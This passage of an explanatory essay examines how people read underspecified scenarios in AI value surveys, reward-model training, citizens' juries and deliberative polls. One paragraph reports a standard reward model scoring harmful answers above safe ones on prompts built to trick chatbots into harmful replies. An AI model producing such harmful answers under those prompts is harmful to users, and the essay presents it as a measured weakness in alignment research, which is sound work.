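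The chatbot trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and was about as capable. Participants also agreed on most statements, but general statements are easy to agree on. One principle asked for the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". A voter might take this to mean presenting both sides of every question, or saying what the evidence shows. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the chatbot trained on the public's list explained at length why it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's list declined to answer. On political questions, the chatbot trained on the public's list was more likely to decline. Huang and colleagues consider these behaviours consistent, since the moon landing question is about evidence and the political ones are about opinion. That is a sensible reading of "objective",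 but we can't tell from the votes whether the voters shared it.

### From ranked replies to a rulebook

In 2025, OpenAI asked people about particular AI replies to compare public opinion with its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, and they could write their explanations in their native language.

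Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 synthetic prompts, which no real user had sent. The prompts concerned matters on which people might want different things from a chatbot. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

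These steps involve a lot of interpretation. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into my mum's online bank account?" Reply A explains how to reset the password. Reply B explains how to get legal authority to manage her money. Reply C declines to help.

The respondent has to picture who is asking. Someone who pictures a daughter whose mother wants help with her bills will probably rank A first, while someone who pictures a son looking for money will rank it last. Their written explanations might show this difference, but not if they only say "A is the most useful" or "A is dangerous".

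The ranking model has to interpret both the prompt and the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that the Model Spec leaves a lot open, and that the rankings depend on which language model applies it. For example, the instruction to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to several different rankings. OpenAI also thinks the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the text of the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec would help show how much.

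OpenAI divided the proposed changes to the Model Spec into clarifications, where what participants wanted fitted the existing principles but the wording allowed another reading, and changes of principle, where what they wanted conflicted with those principles. The right category can depend on what participants pictured, which their rankings don't show. Suppose most of them put A first, while the ranking model puts it last because it interprets the Model Spec as forbidding help with unauthorised access. If the participants pictured a mother who had agreed, they may fully accept that principle, and OpenAI only needs to clarify that it doesn't apply when the account holder consents. If they would give the instructions to anyone, they reject the principle.

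OpenAI tried two ways of drafting proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. This favours wording that works on that ranking model, and another model might interpret it differently. In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted the changes. A language model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported, contradicted or had no bearing on the intention behind each change. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as the importance of indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but could not have read the answers of a much larger group.

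Staff then reviewed the proposals internally and considered matters that participants had not been asked about. Participants had judged each prompt in isolation, giving their views on erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, including one on political content, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports. It postponed or rejected others.

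OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It says that finding out would require asking people about each proposed change and its effects on the model. The lack of this check is the most serious weakness in the procedure, because a misreading at any earlier step could remain in the final proposals. If participants had pictured the daughter and OpenAI had shown them a rule that also helped the son, they would probably have noticed the difference.

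A chatbot that follows the finished rule also has to interpret the user's request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. A rule that allows password help when the mother has agreed must therefore also cover the usual case, in which the chatbot can't tell whether she has. OpenAI says its regular reasons for revising the Model Spec include ambiguities that reasonable people would resolve differently. It has made further changes since the survey, including an August 2026 update, described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The 80% figure applies only to the 2025 version.

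### What written criteria add

The same survey also asked people what a good reply should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used these answers to study the reasons behind the rankings. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants rated six criteria that a reply might meet, from −10 for something the chatbot should strongly avoid to 10 for something it should certainly do. They could also write their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

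Language models then removed criteria that were ambiguous, largely irrelevant to the prompt or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The researchers released this collection as CoVal-full, along with a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by scoring new replies against them, then checking whether people preferred the higher-scoring replies. The test used 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants, 685 from the original survey and 297 new. For each prompt, participants ranked three replies: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

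When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's overall ranking better, putting two replies in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core.

The best benchmark for the 60% is how often two participants agree with each other, since no score can match two people who want opposite things. Hitzig and colleagues calculated this, but they show it only as a line on a chart and don't state the number. A made-up case gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the more popular reply in every pair. Two people chosen at random would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and even a perfect score would match individuals only 70% of the time. A score that picked the more popular reply in 75% of pairs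 would match individuals 60% of the time:

> 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

That is close to the published results, so the low figure for individuals may largely reflect disagreement among the participants rather than a failure of the criteria.

The 75% figure needs more caution. For the four original replies, the scores matched the crowd's order only 61% of the time with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core, even though the people who wrote the criteria had just read those replies. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the 75% because the two sets of replies differed. The new replies had more similar scores, which should have made the crowd's order harder to predict, but one of them had been rewritten to meet the criteria, which may have made the order easier to predict.

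Criteria show what people want from a reply, but only indirectly what they pictured. In one of the prompts, a parent asks for help talking to their child "about our beliefs on being gay". The parent doesn't mention the child's age, what the family believes or whether the child might be gay. One of the four criteria in CoVal-core is that the reply should encourage the parent to express unconditional love, whatever the child's sexual orientation. A participant might want this because they pictured a gay teenager who is afraid of rejection, or because they think all parents should say it to all children. GPT-5 Thinking's reply to the prompt included questions about the child's age, the reason for the conversation, the parent's beliefs and what the parent hoped to achieve, all of which participants had to guess or do without.

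The criteria still rule out some explanations. A ranking alone can't show whether people liked a reply for its warmth or its length, but a highly rated criterion about love makes warmth the more likely reason. Some criteria also state a condition. One person wanted a reply about universal basic income to stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence". If participants had written conditions about the user's situation, such as "if the child may be gay", researchers would have learned more about how they read the hypotheticals. In some other methods, respondents are asked for such conditions directly or can ask questions before they answer.

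The filtering may also have removed evidence of unusual readings. A reader who thought the parent was gay might have asked for advice on coming out to a child. A language model that read the prompt in the usual way could have discarded this request as irrelevant.

CoVal-core, the short version, leaves out still more. Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to keep to economics, perhaps because they pictured a student writing an essay. Others wanted it to discuss the drawbacks for women, perhaps because they pictured someone trying to justify polygyny. CoVal-core includes a criterion about gender equality but none about keeping to economics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

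They also warn that the six criteria supplied with each prompt may have influenced participants or missed things that mattered to them. Research on AI-generated pictures suggests that supplied criteria can miss such things. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), criteria developed with community members included details that language models had left out, such as the black circular membrane on the mridangam, a South Indian drum.

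### Sorting disagreements by cause

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of annotators' disputes into ten types, grouped into four classes: underspecified requests, the style of the reply, refusals and errors. About a fifth of the disputes involved an underspecified request. Differences in how annotators read the request may have contributed to more disputes than that, because some of the other causes also depend on what annotators picture.

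About 10% of disputes involved how complex the reply should be. In one, a user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. An annotator who imagines the user as a curious child will prefer a simpler answer than an annotator who imagines a physics student. Safety played a part in 16% of the disputes in one collection and none in the other. One safety dispute was about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where an annotator's judgement depends largely on what they think the owner has in mind. A dispute can have several causes, so these percentages can't be added together.

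Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, propose a different classification, based on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. They argue that labelling data is a form of measurement, so a team should ask whether the labels capture what it meant to measure, and not only whether annotators agree. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

| Source | What has gone wrong | Possible remedy |
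|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain or replace the annotator |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | The item itself lacks the necessary information | Change or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories |
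| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator is answering, such as an AI in a study of human preferences | Remove those annotators |

The bank vignette's main problem is what Harvey and colleagues call impossibility. The text doesn't say whether the customer is being robbed, so clearer instructions would not help Ben and Anna. Someone trying to learn about values needs to separate them from construals, but the classification doesn't fully do this because "subjectivity" includes both values and assumptions.

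High agreement can also be misleading. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a project that classified violence on television. The researchers worked so hard to make their coders agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Few viewers would have grouped them together. A survey of chatbot replies could go wrong in the same way if detailed instructions taught participants to read the prompts as the developer does, while the public still read them differently.

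Kraus and Kroll recommend keeping disagreements about subjective matters in the data instead of replacing them with a majority vote. They also recommend small pilot studies to find out whether the task's design causes disagreements. These pilots would be a good opportunity to ask people what they pictured when they read the hypotheticals.

Researchers also rarely ask annotators the same question twice to check for inconsistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported such a check. According to *Beyond Consensus*, the same team found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. If participants in OpenAI's survey were similarly inconsistent, asking them again on another day would have removed some of their disagreements with the ranking model and produced new ones.

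*Beyond Consensus* also finds that methods for learning from disagreement focus more on differences between annotators than on features of the text or the task. Such a system might learn that older people tend to approve of the bank's freeze without learning that they tend to picture a retired man. It would then predict their answers well for the original vignette but badly for one about a tenant.

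### What happens when developers pool the answers

To train a chatbot on annotators' comparisons, developers first train a *reward model*, which learns to score replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's.

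*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out mathematically what a model learns from people's answers. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects those answers but is missing from the model's training data. An annotator's income or mood can be hidden context, and so can the situation they picture. The paper gives the example of annotators who interpret their instructions differently.

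Reward models usually assume that each reply has a single value, *u*, and that people choose between two replies with this probability:

> P(A preferred to B) = e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B))

If the values are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's value increases. Training finds the values that best fit the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, these values rank the replies by their average win rate, which is how often people prefer a reply to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common.

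For example, suppose 60% of people who read the request about the mother's bank account picture the daughter who is helping with the bills. They like the password instructions (A) best, then the advice on legal authority (B), then the refusal (C). The other 40% picture the son who is after the money. They like B best, because it gives him nothing he could misuse, then C, then A. The table shows how often people prefer each reply to the others.

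| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reset the password | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: get legal authority | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first because B has the highest average, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The best-fitting values imply that only 42% do. This estimate is too low because the model has to fit every comparison using one value per reply, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's value.

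The result also depends on which replies people see. Without the refusal, A would have won by 60% to 40%. A developer that chooses the replies can therefore affect which one wins, even if nobody's opinion changes and hardly anybody wants the reply it added.

B may well be the best answer when a chatbot can't tell who is asking. But the comparisons don't show whether people disagree about values. They might all want to help the daughter and stop the son, and then a rule that depends on the mother's consent would satisfy everyone. The same percentages could also come from people who all picture a stranger with unknown motives, if 60% of them care more about being helpful and 40% care more about preventing theft. A rule about consent would not settle that disagreement. A reward model would learn the same values from both groups.

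The Borda count also appears in CoVal, although the theorem is about reward models and OpenAI used its survey to propose changes to a document. Hitzig and colleagues got the crowd's ranking by averaging the positions people gave each reply, which produces the same order as a Borda count. In the bank example, the average positions are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so B again comes first. CoVal's scores match this averaged ranking 75% of the time, but the ranking may order two replies differently from the way most people would.

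Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 50 points. Users gain an average of 9.2 points from the mention, but 80% of them vote against it. The researchers proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the bank example, a mistake might cost the mother her savings or merely delay a bill, but a comparison would count one vote in either case.

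Pooling is less harmful when hidden context affects the value of every reply independently and in the same random way, because the reward model will then usually rank the replies by their average value. Differences in construal are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, whether the user is the daughter or the son matters a great deal for the value of the password instructions but much less for the value of a refusal.

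Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a range of values for each reply instead of a single one. They tested it on comparisons in which some annotators had judged how helpful the replies were and others how harmless, without giving the model the criterion used in each comparison. The text of the replies explained 53% of the variation in the values that one version learned from the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The lower figure for the mixed data indicated that the model lacked information that had affected the annotators' judgements.

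The ranges also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for a version of the new model that scored each reply by the low end of its range. This version was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful replies to ordinary prompts (66% against 68%).

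A wide range shows that people's answers vary for a reason missing from the model's data, but not whether they picture different users, hold different values or are inconsistent. More detailed answers can help somewhat. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when annotators differ in unrecorded ways, developers need preferences among three replies rather than just two. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked four, so their data can show which preferences go together. In the bank example, the rankings would reveal a group that puts the password instructions first and another that puts them last. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers themselves examine the replies with the widest ranges before releasing a model. It would also be useful to ask respondents whether they had pictured the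 daughter or the son in those cases.

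## Scenarios in citizens' juries and assemblies

Survey respondents who have pictured different users could also discover the difference by talking to one another. They would have time to do so in a *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations, or in a *citizens' jury*, a smaller version. If Anna and Ben sat on a jury about the bank's freeze, a witness could tell them how often the alarm is right, much as an interviewer can explain a question in a conversational interview. Ben could ask what happens on a Friday night, and Anna would hear about the tenant, whom she had not considered. By the time they voted, they might be judging the same freeze. Records of real juries only partly support this hope.

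### Accurate systems and explainable ones

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of two citizens' juries held in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members and spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and selected 36 of the 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in characteristics such as age, ethnicity and education. They also tried to match the jurors' comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey.

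For two days, jurors learned about AI and data protection law, and heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations. They then considered four scenarios, in which a hospital wants to diagnose strokes, the health service wants to match donated kidneys to patients, a company wants to shortlist job applicants, and a police force wants to select offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each scenario, the organisation has to choose one of three imaginary AI systems. The accuracy figures in the table come from *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The ICO helped to commission the juries.

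| Scenario | Chose system A (fully explained, right 75% of the time) | Chose system B (partly explained, right 85% of the time) | Chose system C (unexplained, right 95% of the time) | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

A full explanation meant someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a partial one meant they would know which factors mattered but not how.

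In the health scenarios, jurors mostly wanted the right answer quickly. They pointed out that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and one group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came up. In the other two scenarios, they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant improve or show an offender what to work on, and could expose bias. No juror concluded that AI systems should give explanations in every context.

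### What the jurors still had to fill in

These votes seem to show that people value explanations more in recruitment than in medicine, but some of the difference may come from what jurors took "95% accurate" to mean. The figure is easier to understand in medicine, where a patient either has had a stroke or hasn't. In recruitment, jurors gave accuracy little weight because they doubted that there was a single best person for the job. If no fact settles who should be on the shortlist, it is unclear what the system gets right 95% of the time.

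Other jurors did not accept the scenario's stipulation that system C was nearly always right. One doubted that AI could discern something "as abstract as potential to reoffend". Readers of trolley dilemmas have similar doubts, but this juror had spent days hearing evidence and questioning experts.

Jurors also attributed different properties to the same system. In the kidney scenario, a Manchester juror called system C the fairest because it judged "organ suitability alone", while a Coventry juror expected its data to be "hugely skewed" towards people already in better health, though both may have wanted kidneys allocated fairly. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, some jurors expected AI to inherit human bias and others hoped it would correct that bias. One Manchester group thought system A would involve more contact with police officers and take an offender's remorse into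 account, although the organisers had defined the systems by their accuracy and explanations.

The accuracy figures also did not show how many mistakes an explanation would help people catch. In 100 decisions, system A makes 25 mistakes and system C makes five. If explanations helped people find and reverse 20 of system A's mistakes, the two systems would be equally accurate. A juror who pictured an effective appeals process could therefore choose system A for accuracy, while another could choose it because people have a right to know why they were rejected.

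The two juries had the same materials, presentations and facilitators, and their votes were similar in three of the scenarios. In the recruitment scenario, however, Manchester's jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B. If the two groups had held the same views and jurors had voted independently, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence, because it was the most striking of four comparisons and because people who have talked for days do not vote independently. The votes could mean that each jury had developed its own idea of what the shortlisting system did, or that somebody in Coventry argued well for a compromise.

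### Changed opinions and shared construals

Van der Veer and colleagues report only one vote per scenario, which jurors cast after their discussion, so the votes can't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed people about the same trade-off without deliberation. Participants read short definitions and moved a slider between accuracy and explainability for five uses of AI. They also tended to put accuracy first, so that preference may not depend on five days of discussion.

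In a *deliberative poll*, participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several about AI. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) analysed one that the lab held with the technology company Meta, in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. It concerned generative AI and had 1,545 participants, according to *Science and Technology*, a web page of CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab.

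In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum that asked 503 people in India and the United States how they thought AI agents should be used. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, PayPal, Oracle, Cohere and DoorDash among the other companies involved, and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute reports that more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider scope. The lab also held a poll in October 2025 on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups.

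If participants' answers change and a control group's don't, the change probably came from taking part rather than from something else, such as that week's news. But participants receive facts, hear arguments and face social pressure, and the comparison doesn't show which of these changed their answers. Suppose approval of the bank's freeze rises from 50% to 80% during a deliberative poll. Participants may have learned how often the alarm is right and now picture the same odds. A witness's story about a ruined pensioner may have made them more protective without making their readings of the scenario any more alike. Some may still have doubts but have agreed with the rest of their table.

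People can also come to share a construal without changing the totals in a poll. In the earlier variance example, the freedom-minded and protective groups split evenly when they pictured different chances of fraud. They would still split evenly if a witness convinced them all that the chance was 60%, even though this would remove all of the construal variance and leave only a disagreement about values.

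Organisers could measure this directly by asking people before and after the discussion how likely they think fraud is, how long they expect the freeze to last and whom they have in mind. They would then need to compare the spread of answers both within and between discussion groups, because discussion can reduce differences within groups while increasing differences between them. Suppose that at each of two tables of the same size, half the people picture a 50% chance of fraud and the other half picture 95%. The standard deviation is 22.5 percentage points, both at each table and across all participants. After an hour, everybody at one table has settled on 50% and everybody at the other on 95%. The standard deviation is now zero at each table but still 22.5 points across all participants. Someone who observed only one table would conclude that discussion had eliminated the differences.

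Van der Veer and colleagues recorded jurors' reasons but did not take measurements of this kind. *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes a one-day jury of 12 people in 2019 whose results hint at a change in construals. The jurors ranked five ways of managing personal data, including the usual arrangement in which people accept a company's terms of service. That option had come last by a wide margin in the researchers' earlier national survey, but the jurors ranked it third.

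Kennedy and colleagues think this happened because the jurors discussed how hard the alternatives would be to introduce, wondering, for instance, whether Facebook would keep the data it already had. The jurors still ranked the two options with the most personal control highest, so their expectations of the other arrangements may have changed more than their values. However, the survey had different respondents, and 12 people are too few to rule out chance.

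### Whose construal the group adopts

Even if deliberation brings people to a common understanding, they may have adopted it from the organisers. Kennedy and colleagues' jury is an example. Before the first expert talk, the jurors listed 11 criteria for trustworthy data-driven systems. Helen Kennedy, one of the researchers, then gave the talk, which described five benefits and five risks. Most of the questions that followed were about the last risk, that people defer to computers because computers seem objective. The jurors then added six criteria, four of which concerned this risk.

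None of the six reached the top five when jurors ranked the criteria individually that morning. But the five they agreed on at the end of the day included "human fail-safes", an idea that first appeared after the talk. The talk may have given the jurors a concern they would not otherwise have had, or words for one they already had. Kennedy and colleagues argue that any other expert would also have shaped the discussion, and that the facilitator shaped it too by helping to phrase the criteria.

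The organisers of the 2019 juries on explanations knew that some experts call the choice between accuracy and explanations false, since there are ways to explain very accurate systems. They kept it to give jurors a clear choice. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also acknowledge that the juries may have heard too much about the systems' accuracy and that the organisers left out information about robustness, how well a system copes with unusual conditions. McGrath (2021) argues in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, a re-analysis of the juries, that other measures and other forms of explanation could have led to different findings.

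The wording of the questions may also have encouraged jurors to picture the majority of patients, who would be diagnosed correctly. When ICO and The Alan Turing Institute presented the results to people from industry, some asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. Anna and Ben differ in much the same way, but here the question may have led nearly all the jurors to imagine a correctly diagnosed patient.

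The witnesses could have had a similar effect. According to van der Veer and colleagues, jurors in the health scenarios heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The researchers acknowledge this may have affected the comparison between health care and the other fields.

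*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of about 20 Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system that rations electricity during a shortage. The jurors decided which households and values should come first. The organisers used fiction and AI-generated pictures to help them imagine the situation, which probably made their interpretations more alike by supplying one for them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman conclude that the method included people whom AI ethics usually leaves out, but also limited how jurors could frame the problem.

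People may take different things from two briefings that contain the same facts. *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people learned about a plan to replace parking spaces with bike lanes, benches and greenery. Half read text with still pictures, and the others watched a narrated video walk along the street that linked each fact to a landmark. The video group remembered more. In conversations with AI assistants afterwards, they also mentioned who would benefit from the plan more often and gave more positive feedback. A briefing's format could therefore influence which residents a jury has in mind.

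### Balanced evidence and balanced panels

Defenders of citizens' juries can reply that a survey also imposes a framing, usually in a few sentences that nobody can question. A jury at least has safeguards. In the juries on explanations, three independent reviewers checked the scenarios, presentations and witness instructions for bias towards either side. Experts argued opposing cases, and jurors could question all of them. The researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons had not designed or run the juries.

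These safeguards mainly protect against a briefing that favours one answer. They help less when both sides accept the same description of the problem. An expert who argues for accuracy and one who argues for explanations can both assume that one must be traded off against the other, and a reviewer who checks for bias towards either side may find none.

Organisers can also let participants call their own witnesses, such as the tenant whose flat has gone or an engineer who rejects the trade-off. But participants have to realise that something is missing before they can ask for it, and the people who read half of the arguments about the school merger thought they had enough information. In the juries on explanations, the organisers chose the witnesses.

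A varied group is more likely to notice a gap, because somebody may know about it from experience. In Kennedy and colleagues' jury, one member worked in financial services, and the others listened closely to what she said about credit scoring. However, the quotas organisers normally use do not guarantee the right variety. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) simulated selecting panels from 1,151 people in the UK. Panels with quotas for demographics and political party reflected the group's range of concern about climate change no better than random panels did. Quotas for climate concern itself worked much better.

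By the same logic, a jury on the bank's freeze could match the census perfectly and still include nobody who has had a payment held. The organisers would have to ask applicants about their experience of scams and frozen payments to be reasonably sure of including people like Anna and people like Ben.

### Readers who never saw the scenario

A jury's recommendation usually goes to people who did not hear the evidence. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider different rules on explanations for different fields instead of a general rule. A hospital manager buying a system to decide which patients receive talking therapy first might read only that the public prefers accuracy to explanations in health care. But Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model that can explain its decisions is sometimes as accurate as one that can't. In that case, the jurors'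 votes are no reason to choose the unexplained system. The jurors chose it only when it was 20 percentage points more accurate than the fully explained one, a condition that the short version of their verdict omits.

Most of the jurors' reasons would not apply to the therapy system either. They thought an explanation would be of little use to a stroke patient partly because the decision was urgent and rested on medical facts the patient could not change. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute kept more of this reasoning by turning the findings into questions about whether the decision is urgent, whether the person can change the factors behind it, whether the data come from a scientific or a social process, and how much room there is for bias. By these tests, choosing who gets therapy first may be more like recruitment than like diagnosing a stroke.

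The list is still the organisations' interpretation and draws on their meetings with industry as well as the juries. The jurors wrote reports in their own words, but van der Veer and colleagues did not ask them to confirm the themes the researchers found in their reasons. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with the people it surveyed.

A short recommendation can also be too vague for people who missed the discussion. Kennedy and colleagues' jurors wanted "human fail-safes" after hearing that people trust computers too readily. A bank that read only that phrase might decide that a complaints line was enough, since a human would answer it. The jurors might have wanted an employee to review every account freeze, which would cost much more.

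Governments may also do little with the public input they receive. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined open consultations about AI in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). They found that officials had not created a way to respond to the comments, and that much of what people said was lost before it reached policy. Recommendations from citizens' assemblies can be lost in the same way, though these consultations were not assemblies.

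### Deliberation through AI agents

Few people can spend five days on a jury, and many questions about AI will never be put to one. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, propose that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent first interviews the person it will represent, then joins a text discussion with other people's agents. The agents each send one message per round, while another AI drafts a policy and revises it as they respond.

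Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The agents taking part agreed on a text at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with it. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget among four priorities because they wanted a task with real disagreement. The easy agreement may have been genuine, but it would also occur if each side read a general statement in its own way, which is harder to do with a percentage.

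The budgets also allowed them to measure each person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one that the person wanted:

> similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to divide the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. In 5,947 discussions, simulated people had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents built on one particular language model. Someone who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore gain influence unrelated to how many people share their view.

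Anthis and colleagues then tested the process with 746 real participants. Each participant also tried joining the discussion personally, alongside four AI agents playing other people, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but participants preferred being represented by an agent to the single AI. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

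They did not test whether agents preserve people's readings of a scenario. Suppose Ben tells his agent that the bank should not freeze payments, and another agent brings up the retired man. Ben's agent must then guess whether Ben would make an exception, unless the interview covered it. Agents built on the same language model might fill such gaps in similar ways, which would make their discussion show more common ground than the people they represent have. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with opposing political positions drifted towards their model's leanings as they debated.

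The participants also changed their own views less when an agent spoke for them than when they took part directly. This matters if the process is partly meant to widen what people imagine, because Anna's agent could discuss the tenant at length without Anna ever thinking of her.

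## Writing scenarios that leave less open

Anna would have days to learn about the tenant in a citizens' jury but perhaps a minute in a survey, so the survey's author has to state the important facts in the text. This is difficult because readers infer other facts from the ones stated.

### What readers infer from "a democracy"

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using military force against an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some participants read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Earlier researchers had used the scenario to test whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy.

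But the word "democracy" also changed where readers thought the country was and made them more likely to picture a rich country with a mostly white and Christian population and an alliance with the United States. The two versions therefore lacked information equivalence, and someone who opposed the attack might have cared about the alliance and not about democracy at all.

Dafoe and colleagues detected this with *placebo tests*, which look for an effect where there should be none. They asked participants about ten other features of the country, such as its region, religion and oil reserves. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that participants would not treat these features as results of its form of government. Participants had received the versions at random, but the two groups who read the shortest text gave different answers about all ten features.

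Readers had mostly inferred what tends to accompany democracy in the real world, so a scenario writer can predict many inferences by asking what usually accompanies a stated fact. For example, a customer's age may suggest how used she is to online banking.

The researchers then compared three remedies. Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a country in the news, made no difference. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about alliances, trade and closely related matters such as joint military exercises, but seldom removed them. Readers of the two versions still held different beliefs about the country's region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

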